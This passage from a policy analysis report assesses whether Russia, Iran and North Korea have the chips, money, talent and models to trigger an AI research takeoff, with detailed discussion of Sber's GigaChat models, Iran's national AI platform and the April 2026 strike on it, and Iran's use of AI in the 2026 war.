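Tadepalli's estimate, from late October 2026, is more favourable to an explosion. He separates efficiency (how much work AI does per unit of compute) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do). Both must improve fast enough, because the tasks that still need people will slow the research if only efficiency improves. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers does not grow.

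He estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). Each has to exceed 1. When he drew every input at random from its plausible range, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. His efficiency figure is close to other published ones, such as the 1.2 he cites from Davidson and Houlden, but all these estimates rest on sparse data about past progress.

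His result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues because they ask whether the feedback is strong enough now, while he asks whether acceleration would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued. He acknowledges that his model leaves out the compute that experiments need. A shortage of that compute could prevent an explosion in many of the draws where his conditions hold.

Besides the software loop, Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, which produce better AI. They consider this loop already active at individual companies. A state that could not freely sell AI services abroad or buy chips with the proceeds would benefit much less from it.

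Premise 1 looks right for present methods. Nobody appears to have shown AI systems repeatedly improving their successors with a small stock of chips, and it is uncertain whether the process can sustain itself even with a very large one.

### What if someone finds a much cheaper method?

The best hope for a small actor is a method that needs far fewer chips than current ones. The human brain is some evidence that such a method is possible. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over the roughly 30 years it takes to become a productive adult, that comes to about 10²⁴ operations, one five-hundredth of Epoch's estimate for training Grok 4.

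A thousand H100s, at 40% of their theoretical speed, could do 10²⁴ operations in about a month. They could then run the equivalent of about 400 human researchers. If the estimates for the brain are roughly correct, the laws of physics do not prevent a country with a thousand chips from building something dangerous. But those estimates are very uncertain and leave out whatever evolution contributed before birth, and nobody knows how to write software that learns as efficiently as a brain.

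The leading laboratories could plausibly overlook a method that needs few chips, because they have plenty and so have little reason to look for one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers who faced a permanent shortage of chips might develop algorithms that made better and better use of small training runs, and they note that academic groups already do this to some extent. Papers on AI methods are also easy to obtain in Moscow or Tehran, and some kinds of research, such as writing better instructions for a model or building tools around it, need little compute.

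The evidence on past progress suggests that having few chips would hold a project back. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of frontier models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. This may be because many of the best methods give their full benefit only to developers with a great many chips, in which case a small project might test a very good idea and see hardly any improvement. The difference may instead reflect what laboratories have chosen to look for. Eth and Davidson consider it an open question whether past advances such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, depended on growing hardware.

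They also imagine AI research moving away from costly training altogether, perhaps towards systems that researchers design explicitly, piece by piece. But in their account, a huge workforce of automated researchers makes this change when only hardware is scarce. A country with a thousand chips would have to make the discovery with people and whatever AI it could run or rent. It would be at a severe disadvantage against laboratories that can test thousands of ideas, though it could still find the right one by luck.

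A small state lucky enough to find such a method would also have to keep it secret. A closed state might do this better than a company whose employees change jobs, but its rivals could also find the method themselves. If OpenAI ran the same brain-like software on the roughly 870,000 H100e that it was probably using for research and development at the end of 2025, it would have the equivalent of about 350,000 researchers, compared with the small state's 400. The small state would therefore have to overtake the leaders before they could learn the method and use it.

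## What can Russia build?

Russia has the strongest AI industry of the three sanctioned states. On 26 November 2026 Sberbank, its largest bank, released GigaChat 4, a language model with 708 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). It is among the largest models published for free commercial use. Despite its size, it supports premise 2, because training it probably took about a hundredth of the compute of the largest training run with a published estimate.

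### Who builds Russian models?

The best-known developers are Sberbank (now called Sber), the search company Yandex and the online bank T-Bank. The Russian state controls Sber through its National Wealth Fund, and the United States has put the bank under blocking sanctions.

A developer can train a model from scratch or take an existing open-weight model and train it further, which costs far less. Yandex built the Pro version of YandexGPT 5 from Qwen2.5, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, but trained the much smaller Lite version from scratch. T-Bank built T-Pro 2.0 on Alibaba's Qwen3. In RIA Novosti's *ИИ-модели от Google обогнали ChatGPT-5 по качеству работы с русским языком* (2025), an engineer at MWS AI, part of the Russian telecoms group MTS, said that developers could train open Chinese models further on Russian and get results as good as the best Western models. In his company's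 own test of how well models read Russian documents and images, two Google models came first and the Chinese ones only made the top ten.

Sber says that it trains its models from scratch, but The Moscow Times (2025) wrote in January 2025 that code from China's DeepSeek formed the basis of GigaChat MAX, then Sber's best model. A developer that uses another company's code or design, but not its weights, still has to pay for the whole training run. Sber's *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, the documentation for the next generation, acknowledges that DeepSeek V3 inspired the design but says that the weights do not derive from any other model.

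That claim seems plausible for the recent models. Sber has published intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, for both GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4. Outsiders can compare these with the Chinese models, so a false claim would be fairly easy to expose. However, according to Sber's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, the training corpus included about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of synthetic text, much of it questions, solutions and notes that AI models wrote. If stronger foreign models wrote a lot of that text, GigaChat learned partly from them.

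### How good is GigaChat 4?

GigaChat 4 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks, or experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. It therefore uses 41 billion of its 708 billion parameters per token, so it takes much less compute to train and run than its full size suggests. *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the compact version of the weights still needs 16 H100s to run.

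GigaChat 4 can take in about a million tokens at once. Ordinary attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, needs more memory as the text gets longer. Of the model's 64 attention layers, 48 use a kind that saves memory by compressing the earlier text, and the other 16 use a method from DeepSeek that uses only selected parts of it. Combining these methods in a model this large takes skill, though rivals had already published both.

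Sber reports some strong results for GigaChat 4. AiF's *GigaChat 4 от Сбера. Модель решает сложные задачи и действует автономно*, which carries the bank's account of the launch, gives the model 86 points for conversation in Russian, ahead of the Chinese models Qwen 3.5 (82) and GLM-5.3 (73). In general tasks it tied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 87. Sber also reports 80.89% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but that result is hard to interpret because OpenAI said in February 2026 that leading models had been trained on some of the test's problems.

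The most important result here is GigaChat 4's low score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks. It scored 35.40%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.34%. Automated AI research would consist largely of long engineering tasks, so GigaChat 4 seems to be weak in the kind of work a takeoff needs. Its predecessor had the same weakness. Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* reports that the earlier model almost matched DeepSeek V3.2 on average, at 60.1 against 61.0, but got less than half DeepSeek's score on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work through a computer's command line.

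All the figures for GigaChat 4 come from Sber. Two days after the release, Faisal found that no independent evaluator had tested the model. He also noted that Sber's published comparison left out the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8. The comparison includes no closed American models either, so it cannot show that GigaChat 4 has reached the frontier, even if every score is accurate.

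Still, Sber is improving quickly. It reports that GigaChat 3.1 solved 8.6% of the SWE-bench Verified problems and GigaChat 3.5 solved 42.6%, although it may have changed how it ran the test.

Sber has also released Evolution, a framework for improving AI agents automatically. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* describes how the framework analyzes an agent's mistakes, revises its stored skills and keeps only the changes that improve results. This is a small version of a self-improving loop, but it changes the agent's procedures without changing the underlying model, so Sber would still have to train a new model to get a better one.

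### Does Sber claim parity?

Sber's executives have made bold claims before. In November 2025 the company's head of technology, Andrei Belevtsev, said that world-class AI needs colossal resources and world-class research teams, and that Sber had both (CNews, *«Сбер» выложил в открытый доступ линейку передовых российских нейросетевых моделей*, 2025). He was presenting a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, which was still in training, and called it the strongest model for Russian-language tasks, better even than DeepSeek (Gazeta.Ru, *Сбер открыл доступ к серии своих передовых AI-разработок*, 2025).

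The bank's later figures undermine that claim. On MERA, a Russian benchmark, the preview beat an early-2025 version of DeepSeek V3 by 0.683 to 0.677. But Sber also reports four tests that compare models' answers head to head, at least two of them in Russian. The preview averaged 43.6 on these, compared with 74.4 for DeepSeek and 59.1 for Sber's own previous flagship. The finished version, GigaChat 3.1, averaged 81.6, higher than that DeepSeek model, but by then DeepSeek had newer ones.

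Russian models also did poorly in outside rankings from the same period. A Wall Street Journal article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, apparently from December 2025, reported that the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, where users vote on models' answers. It ranked below older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. We can infer little from this about GigaChat 4, which came out almost a year later, but it is a good reason to wait for independent tests before believing Sber's own.

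Some prominent Russians have been more candid. Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, said in 2025 that "the vast majority of our industries are millions of light years away from AI". He was talking about how little Russian industry uses AI, so it is a stretch to quote him as admitting that GigaChat is far behind. Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, acknowledged a Russian lag in September 2026. His admission deserves more weight than a launch-day claim of parity, because his company sells Russian AI and gains nothing by criticizing it.

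### How much compute did GigaChat 4 take?

For most language models, the compute used in training is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To process one token, the model does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

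N is 41 billion for GigaChat 4. Press reports of the release give no figure for D, so the best guide is GigaChat 3, though sources disagree about its figure too. immers.cloud, a company that rents out chips, says Sber trained it on over 20 trillion tokens, while *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, a listing in the software directory SourceForge, gives 14 trillion. Sber's 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens would nearly close the gap, but according to the listing, the 14 trillion already includes synthetic data.

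The table shows how much the answer depends on D. The times assume, as before, 40% of an H100's theoretical speed.

| Assumed training tokens | Training compute | Share of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 trillion | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.7% | 100 days |
| 20 trillion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1% | 142 days |
| 40 trillion | 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2% | 285 days |

The formula leaves out some of the computation used for attention, failed runs, and the later stage in which a model learns from trial and error, which can take a lot of computation. The true total could be two or three times higher, which would not change the conclusion much. Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the middle estimate for GigaChat 4. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed that mark in 2023.

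Together, OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025, roughly 870,000 H100e, could do the 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations of Sber's flagship training run in about four hours. No real training run would spread so neatly over so many chips, but OpenAI could run a great many experiments of that size.

### How many chips does Russia have?

Russia lost its legal supply of AI chips in 2022, when the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan restricted exports after the invasion of Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal analysed United Nations trade data and found that Russia's imports of graphics processors and other chips essential for AI had fallen 84% from their pre-war level, probably by 2024. Over the same period, China and Hong Kong's share of these imports rose from about 22% to 92%.

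If the pre-war level is that of 2021, the two figures together suggest that recorded Chinese chip supply to Russia fell by about a third. For every 100 units of chips Russia imported in 2021, 22 came from China and Hong Kong. Three years later it imported 16 units, of which about 15 came from China and Hong Kong. People often read the second figure as a sign that China has filled the gap, but China's share rose because nearly everyone else stopped selling.

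Trade data are incomplete, however. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs figures in 2022, so the UN relies on what other countries report selling to Russia. Like the global counts, these data also omit smuggled chips and computing power that Russian companies rent abroad. Computing capacity probably fell less than imports did, because an H100 does about three times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the A100, the chip it replaced.

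The clusters Russian companies have disclosed are small and old. Three Yandex machines with a total of about 3,800 A100s entered the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in November 2021. Sber has disclosed about 700 A100s and 1,000 V100s, an older chip. Together, these chips equal roughly 1,500 H100s in computing power, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Sber almost certainly has access to better chips than the V100s and A100s in its disclosed machines. Those machines would need more than a year for one training run the size of GigaChat 4's, yet Sber released both that model and GigaChat 3.5, which has a different design, within about a year of the GigaChat 3 preview. Sber also says that it trained GigaChat 3.5 at every stage in FP8, an 8-bit number format, and neither the V100 nor the A100 has circuits for FP8 arithmetic. The most direct evidence is the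 GigaChat team's entry for version 3.1 on the MERA website, which lists 32 H100s. Nvidia began shipping the H100 only after the United States had banned sales of such chips to Russia, so Sber must have got them through intermediaries or rented them in another country.

Nobody outside Russia seems to know how many more chips it has, but the models allow a rough estimate. If GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4 were each trained on 20 trillion tokens, the two runs needed about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. About 650 H100s could do that in a year. Sber would need more for experiments, failed runs and serving GigaChat's users, who it said numbered almost 20 million a month in late 2025. A total of a few thousand H100e seems likely. The evidence does not rule out 20,000, which would be just over 1% of OpenAI's stock.

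A middleman can get a few dozen servers through Kazakhstan or Hong Kong, but a frontier cluster takes thousands of matching servers, fast networking equipment and a steady supply of spares. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive now in London, told the Wall Street Journal that "the crucial problem is buying them at scale". Intermediaries charge for the risk, and The Bell's *How Russia is losing the AI race* reported that chips that sell for $30,000 to $40,000 abroad cost more in Russia because of the extra logistics.

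Russia will not be able to make its own AI chips soon. Before the war, TSMC manufactured some of the leading Russian designs, but it stopped in 2022. Russian manufacturers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030. TSMC started selling that generation in 2011, and American manufacturers are now moving to 2 nanometres. A 28-nanometre factory could make useful chips for cars and missiles, but its AI chips would do far less computation per watt than current ones.

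Sber has therefore been looking for Chinese chips, which can run large models. *Import AI 417* (Clark, 2025) relays Huawei's claim that its CloudMatrix system runs DeepSeek-R1 more efficiently, relative to its computing power, than Nvidia's H100 does in published results. The comparison is Huawei's own and covers only inference. The larger uncertainty is how many chips Huawei can spare for Russia while its Chinese customers want more than it can make.

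Any chips that reach Russia also need a safe building and reliable power. Ukrainian strikes have damaged Russian data centres, a danger that Western laboratories do not have to plan for.

### People and money

Russian officials say that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and have not come back. Most of them did not work on AI, so the figure is weak evidence about the few hundred people who could lead a frontier project. Anna Fedosova, who worked in Russia's technology sector and now runs a start-up in Prague, estimates that 70% to 80% of the country's most talented AI workers have left. This is one emigrant's impression, and emigrants may overestimate how many of their peers also left. Still, The Bell found that Yandex and Sber were struggling to hire, partly because most of the people capable of a breakthrough already worked for OpenAI or its American rivals.

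Russian experts have done well abroad. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Kiselev (2026) gives the example of Nebius, a Dutch company set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh. In 2025, Nebius signed a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have won such a contract, because of the sanctions and because foreign customers would not let Russian state agencies have access to their data.

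Without foreign customers, Russian developers depend on a small home market. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* reports that Konstantin Smirnov, an executive at the Russian company DAR, expected big companies' spending on language models from Sber and Yandex to reach several billion roubles by the end of 2025 (a billion roubles is about $11 million at the article's exchange rate). Russian developers therefore have very little of the revenue that helps Western laboratories buy more chips. Russian AI companies also raised only about $30 million in venture capital in the year that OpenAI raised over $6 billion.

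The war makes it harder for the state or the banks to supply the difference. The 2025 federal budget allocated about 13.5 trillion roubles to defence, nearly a third of all spending. The central bank held its main interest rate at 21% from October 2024 until June 2025, when it began to cut it. A data centre is a poor investment at such rates because its chips lose much of their value within a few years.

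Sber itself, though, reported a profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles for 2024, or roughly $17 billion. A hundred thousand H100s would cost $3 billion to $4 billion before middlemen's markups. Sber could pay that if the government wanted a cluster of that size badly enough, so the main obstacle is finding a seller.

### Why military AI comes first

Russia can get much more military benefit from modest AI than from pursuing the distant frontier of AI. A drone that recognises a vehicle can keep flying towards it after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. The software is a small vision model that runs on a computer inside the drone. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described one such Russian weapon, the V2U, which it said could find and choose targets by itself. V2U wreckage contained a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, which many distributors sell for use in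 robots and cameras.

Export controls work badly against parts like these, because a smuggler can carry a useful number in a suitcase and each drone needs only one. The war also gives Russian engineers plenty of combat video to train models on and quick evidence of what works. The resulting weapons could kill a great many people, but they bring Russia no closer to starting a takeoff, because a model that recognises tanks cannot do AI research. Drone development may even slow Russia's work on general models by taking engineers away.

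### Could outsiders be underrating Russia?

GigaChat is the best evidence that they could be. Four years after the export bans, a sanctioned bank trained a model that may compete with good Chinese ones in some areas. GigaChat 3.5 did better than its predecessor with about 40% fewer parameters, which suggests that Sber's engineers are good at economising. *GigaChat Family* (2025), the team's own paper, attributes the shortage of Russian foundation models mainly to the computing resources they require. If that is right, more chips would bring better models fairly quickly.

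Russia also has a strong tradition in mathematics, and the universities that trained its emigrants are still teaching. A few dozen excellent researchers might be enough to find a cheaper way to train models, if one exists. But Sber's published designs mostly adapt methods that other developers had already shown to work. This is sensible for a company with few chips, but it keeps Sber behind those developers.

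Russia has far more electricity than its chips can use, so power would not become a constraint for a long time. The country generates about 1,200 terawatt-hours a year, an average of nearly 140 GW, or about 70 times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Protecting a big site from drones would be difficult, however.

Kiselev is pessimistic because of Russia's institutions. He cites Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science at MIT, who argued that Russia has often invented new technologies but always failed to commercialize them, because property rights are weak and the courts are not independent. This argument explains well why Russia has no OpenAI, but it is less convincing about a secret state project, which would need no customers or investors. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without secure property rights, but its factories could make what those weapons required, whereas Russian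 factories cannot make advanced AI chips.

A large hidden cluster is therefore the surprise to watch for. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw roughly 140 megawatts, enough that its cooling equipment and power lines would be visible in satellite images, though an observer might mistake the site for something else. Finding such a site would seriously weaken premise 2, even though OpenAI already had 17 times as much compute at the end of 2025.

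## What can Iran build?

Iran is much further from the frontier than Russia is. Before its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the reported capacity of its AI computers may have equalled as few as ten H100s, and its best-documented language models were adapted from small foreign ones. On 6 April 2026, an attack on a university in Tehran disabled the national AI platform's chips.

### What did Iran promise, and what arrived?

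In November 2021 the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, urged Iran to become one of the top ten countries in AI. Officials then wrote a roadmap for getting there by 2032. According to Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), the roadmap called for $8 billion of investment, 600,000 trained experts and a 12% share of GDP for AI. Recorded Future doubted that Iran would reach these targets, even though it sells threat intelligence and so has a commercial interest in Iran seeming dangerous.

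The government opened a National AI Organisation in July 2024 to carry out the strategy. Filterwatch's *Control Over Innovation* (2025) reports that the cabinet shelved the organisation on 13 May 2025 in favour of a "headquarters" under the vice-presidency for science. Four days later parliament approved the outline of a bill to revive it. An official from the headquarters was still speaking for the national AI platform in June 2026, so the organisation had probably not been restored by then.

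Iran's national AI platform consists of servers and software that let Iranian companies and universities run AI models inside the country. Officials unveiled a prototype, built with Sharif University of Technology, on 15 March 2025. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) reports that officials planned to give experts limited access first, then release a public test version, and release the final version in March 2026.

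The project delivered some of this. The first limited trials took place in October 2025, according to the Arabic newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed (2026). In January 2026 Hossein Asadi, who represents Sharif in the project, said that 50 to 60 organisations were using the platform. He said "public access" meant access for organisations, which would build services for everyone else. The final version seems to have missed its deadline, since an official later said the first version was nearly finished at the time of the April attack.

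Iran's promised national cluster of graphics chips is harder to confirm. Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, announced in December 2024 that the country's first such data centre would open by 2025. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, could not tell which chips it would use. Filterwatch reports that a centre at Pardis Technology Park reached pilot operation in May 2025. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*, apparently from August 2025, reports Afshin saying the government had bought the equipment and would have every chip running by late September. Officials later said all the platform's graphics chips had been in use before the attack. A working cluster probably existed, but nobody has published independent evidence of its size.

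Afshin also announced the Sahand project, which is supposed to let Iran make its own AI chips. Its first aim is to produce extremely pure silicon wafers. Recorded Future used satellite images to identify a large new building near a silica plant in Sahand. The building shows that somebody is investing there, but not that the investment is related to chips. Even if Iran could make the wafers, it would still lack the machines that print advanced circuits on them.

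### How many chips did Iran have?

There appears to be no public count of Iran's AI chips or list of models. The closest figure comes from Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, which put the capacity of the country's AI infrastructure at about 10 petaflops, or 10¹⁶ operations a second. The plan was to reach 300 to 400 petaflops in 2026 with help from private companies.

The figure is hard to convert into chips because its numerical precision isn't stated. At the 16-bit precision common in AI, 10 petaflops would be about ten H100s. But supercomputing centres usually quote 64-bit performance, and an H100 delivers only about 0.067 petaflops at that precision. If the figure is 64-bit, Iran had the equivalent of about 150 H100s and planned to have 4,500 to 6,000.

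The larger plan is hard to believe because of its likely cost. Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for smuggled chips, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025). If the same markup applies to H100s, each would cost roughly $100,000. The larger plan would then cost about $400 million to $700 million, well above any AI budget Iran has reported. The smaller plan, for 300 to 400 H100s, would cost $27 million to $48 million.

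At the speeds assumed for Sber's training runs, ten H100s would need about 39 years to train a model like GigaChat 4, and 150 would need two and a half years. Ten H100s could train a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in under five months, if they were used for nothing else.

The Revolutionary Guards or another agency might have chips that officials have not mentioned. Iran has long smuggled computer equipment, and its hardware imports come mainly through the United Arab Emirates, according to a European Union report cited by Iran International. But 10,000 smuggled H100s would cost about $1 billion at Iranian prices and would still be less than 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

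### How much money has Iran spent?

Officials at first spoke of investing $20 billion in AI, but The National reports that Iran has earmarked only $115 million. bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap* (2025) breaks this down into $15.6 million in grants to universities and research centres and $100 million in loans for AI projects, both from the National Development Fund, a state fund. A figure of about $215 million also circulates, but it may count the loans twice, since the $115 million already includes them.

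Exchange rates explain some of the disagreement between the other figures. Recorded Future warns that the rates Iranian officials and media use to convert rials are not always realistic. In May 2025, bne IntelliNews used a rate of about 833,000 rials to the dollar. At that rate, the older budgets are worth at least 40% less in dollars, partly because the rial had fallen in the meantime.

| Reported amount | What it was for | How to read it |
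|---|---|---|
| 3.5 trillion tomans (35 trillion rials), "over 83 million dollars" | Approved by the council that oversees AI policy | About $42 million at the May 2025 rate |
| 50 trillion rials, "some $100 million" | AI development in the year to March 2025 | About $60 million at the May 2025 rate |
| $115.6 million | Research and projects, allocated in January 2025 | Mostly loans; an allocation does not show that anyone spent the money |
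| Under $50 million | Iran's investment in AI, according to its communications minister in April 2025 | An admission of weakness, so probably not an understatement of the problem by much |

The minister was comparing Iran with Saudi Arabia, which he said was investing about $20 billion. Officials who want a bigger budget have a reason to exaggerate the gap, and Recorded Future put the Saudi figure at only about $2 billion. Iran's budget is also tiny compared with a leading private laboratory's spending. OpenAI's cloud compute cost $16 billion in 2025, or about $44 million a day. At that rate, the entire $115.6 million would last less than three days, and the grants less than nine hours.

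### Which language models are Iranian?

Iranian developers mostly start from an open-weight model made abroad and train it further on Persian text. The company Part AI built Dorna-2 from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Sber's GigaChat 4 has almost 90 times as many parameters.

Dorna-2 does well against other small models adapted for Persian. *Persian-Phi* (2025) describes a 3.85-billion-parameter rival made by teaching Persian to Microsoft's English-only Phi-3-mini. Only Dorna-2 beat it on the Open Persian LLM Leaderboard, which Dorna-2's own developer, Part AI, created with Amirkabir University. The level of competition is also modest. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.68 on one of the leaderboard's multiple-choice tests and 21 on a version of MMLU Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

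Further training can even make a model worse. *PerCul* (2025) used stories to test how well models understand Persian culture. An earlier Dorna model and another adapted model, PersianMind, both scored below the foreign models they came from. The best open-weight model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scored 71.7% and did not make the top five. On *MELAC* (2025), a broader set of Persian tests, OpenAI's models did best on Persian-language tasks, though they too had trouble with specifically Iranian material. These results are more than a year old, and Iranian developers may have improved since, but they have also had better foreign models to start from.

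The national platform also relied on foreign models. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports that by September 2025 developers had produced more than 20 language models focused on Persian and specialist data. It also reports that the platform hosted more than 20 models, including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. If these are the same models, many of those counted as Iranian were foreign, perhaps with extra training.

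Officials called the platform independent because it would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. That is quite possibly true and a real advantage, but it does not mean Iran trained the models. Sharif's president, Masoud Tajrishi, said the university had been training models in Persian for two years, but he did not say whether it had started from foreign weights.

Iran has built some narrower systems, such as the judiciary's Tenad, which uses more than 110 million court decisions to find conflicting rulings. There appears to be no public evidence that Iran has trained a general-purpose model from scratch on the scale of Russia's.

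### What did the attack destroy?

Sharif's computing centre housed the platform's main hardware. Speaking at the site the day after the attack, Tajrishi said the strike had destroyed "the entire infrastructure", according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning*. Neither the United States nor Israel had officially explained the strikes on universities. Asadi told the Iranian news agency Mehr that all the centre's equipment was gone. The attack cut off 8,000 users of the centre's general computing service and stopped its AI services.

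In June the government announced that it would restore the platform "over the next few days", according to Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped*. The fuller official statement, published by Mehr, shows that this promise covered only the software. Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, who runs the secretariat of the AI headquarters, said that the graphics chips were out of operation but the software had survived in several backups. The government would look to private companies for computing capacity and restore service to existing projects first.

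The reported hardware loss is more credible than most official claims about the platform. Iranian officials had reasons to exaggerate the damage. They wanted to show that their enemies had attacked a civilian university, and Asadi hoped that compensation would pay for new equipment. But Fatemizadeh said that the hardware was not working even while announcing a recovery, when he had reason to play the losses down. Some chips may have survived at Pardis or in private hands. There appears to be no public confirmation that the platform has regained its old capacity, let alone reached the 300 to 400 petaflops planned for 2026.

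### Power, internet access and people

Iran has plenty of oil and gas but suffers frequent power cuts. Mohammed Soliman, a technology expert at the Middle East Institute, told The National that Iran lacks the steady electricity, modern grid and cooling that large data centres need. The war has probably made this worse, since Iran International reports that the country lost a third of its gas capacity. Still, even 6,000 H100s would need only about 8 megawatts, which a determined government could reserve for them, so a shortage of chips would stop Iran long before a shortage of electricity.

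Internet shutdowns do more immediate harm because they keep researchers from new papers, code and models. The authorities imposed an 88-day blackout from 8 January 2026, during mass protests. Shutdowns may also help domestic platforms win users. Asadi said that earlier shutdowns had brought the platform new customers who could no longer reach foreign services, and that the platform was nearly at capacity.

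Iran has capable researchers but has difficulty keeping them. Recorded Future cites a university ranking in which the country's top three universities match or beat Russia's in AI research. The Hoover Institution says that only 50% of Iranian graduates are employed and that poor prospects lead many students to consider emigrating. The National mentions reports of a growing brain drain among AI graduates, but gives no count.

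Official claims about this talent depend heavily on which ranking is used. In June 2026 Afshin placed Iran among the top 12 to 14 countries in AI "knowledge creation", according to *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026) from the state broadcaster Press TV. That is close to Iran's 15th place for AI publications in the SCImago rankings. Six months earlier, however, Afshin had put it 30th in the Nature Index, which covers selected journals. Tehran Times reports that Iran's share of papers at international AI conferences has fallen from 1.9% to 0.5% since 2014. Oxford Insights, a consultancy, ranked Iran 91st in 2024 for its government's readiness to use AI.

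None of these rankings measures the ability to train a large model. Official announcements are good evidence of what Iran's government wants but weak evidence of what it has, especially when they promise something for a future date. Admissions of weakness are more useful for judging what Iran has. For example, at the platform's unveiling, Asadi said that Iran compared poorly with other countries in the region on AI indicators.

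### How did Iran use AI in the 2026 war?

Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (July 2026), the best public account, concludes that AI very likely sped up Iran's existing methods and did not give it new ones. The company sells threat intelligence and could have made more alarming claims, so its restraint makes the report more believable. However, the internet blackouts hid a lot from outside analysts.

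Iranian hackers mostly used AI for routine work. The group APT42 used Google's Gemini to write and debug malware and to invent convincing personas for approaching targets. Another group reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script for deleting databases, then attacked an American vehicle-tracking service in April.

Recorded Future thinks AI helped Iran most with propaganda. One group, Explosive Media, made Lego-style videos mocking Donald Trump and said AI let it make a two-minute video in about a day. The group calls itself independent but told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer. In a separate campaign, 47 fake accounts drew over 40 million views with AI-generated scenes of American casualties and grief.

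There is much less evidence from the battlefield. Before the war, the Revolutionary Guards had advertised drones and missiles that used AI to find their targets. Recorded Future found no public examination from between 28 February and 1 June that identified AI components in a downed Iranian drone. The Guards did not mention AI in their wartime statements about their missile attacks either, although they had boasted for years about using it in missiles. In June 2025 Ukraine had found an Nvidia Jetson module in an Iranian-designed drone that Russia was using, and Russia reportedly supplied Iran with drone technology during the war. Iran may therefore have had such weapons, but nobody has confirmed that it used them.

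At home, Iran's security services have had access to FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system, since 2019. An Iranian security researcher believes they used it during the crackdown on protesters in January 2026. FindFace, Gemini and ChatGPT are all foreign, and Iran's hackers could keep using the American models after the attack on Sharif because those models run on chips outside Iran.

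## What can North Korea build?

North Korea probably has the least AI capacity of the three sanctioned states, although outsiders know too little about its computers to be sure. Its researchers publish work on small models for tasks such as recognising faces and, according to South Korean analysts, use old graphics cards. Its hackers steal enough cryptocurrency in a year to pay for tens of thousands of advanced chips, but the country might not find anyone willing to sell them.

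### How do outsiders know anything?

State media are a good guide to what the leadership wants. In March 2025 Kim Jong Un told weapons researchers that drones and AI were the most important fields to develop, according to *North Korea's National Cyber–AI Strategy under Kim Jong-un* (Yoon Hoonhee, 2025). State media contain much less information about money, because the government publishes its budgets only as percentage changes. Planned science spending rose 9.5% in 2024 and 9.0% in 2025, while the whole budget rose 3.4% and 3.8%. Science is clearly a priority, but these figures include space research, and nobody can work out an AI budget from them.

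North Korean scientific journals show which methods the country's civilian researchers know. Yoon warns that many of the papers are only a page or two long and that military research stays secret, so the journals may understate what the country can do.

Defectors can describe how a university or workplace operated when they left. In NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, one defector named international exchange, internet access and high-performance hardware as the main difficulties. But few defectors are likely to have seen a secret programme, and their knowledge goes out of date.

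South Korea's intelligence service may know far more than it publishes, but readers cannot check its claims, and it has a professional stake in the threat being taken seriously. Companies that investigate cyberattacks have firmer evidence because they can take malware apart and sometimes watch fraudsters at work. They learn a lot this way about the AI tools North Koreans use, but very little about the computers in Pyongyang.

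All these observers could miss a secret cluster of advanced chips, and North Korea, which expanded its nuclear arsenal under sanctions, might well try to hide one.

### What do North Korean researchers work on?

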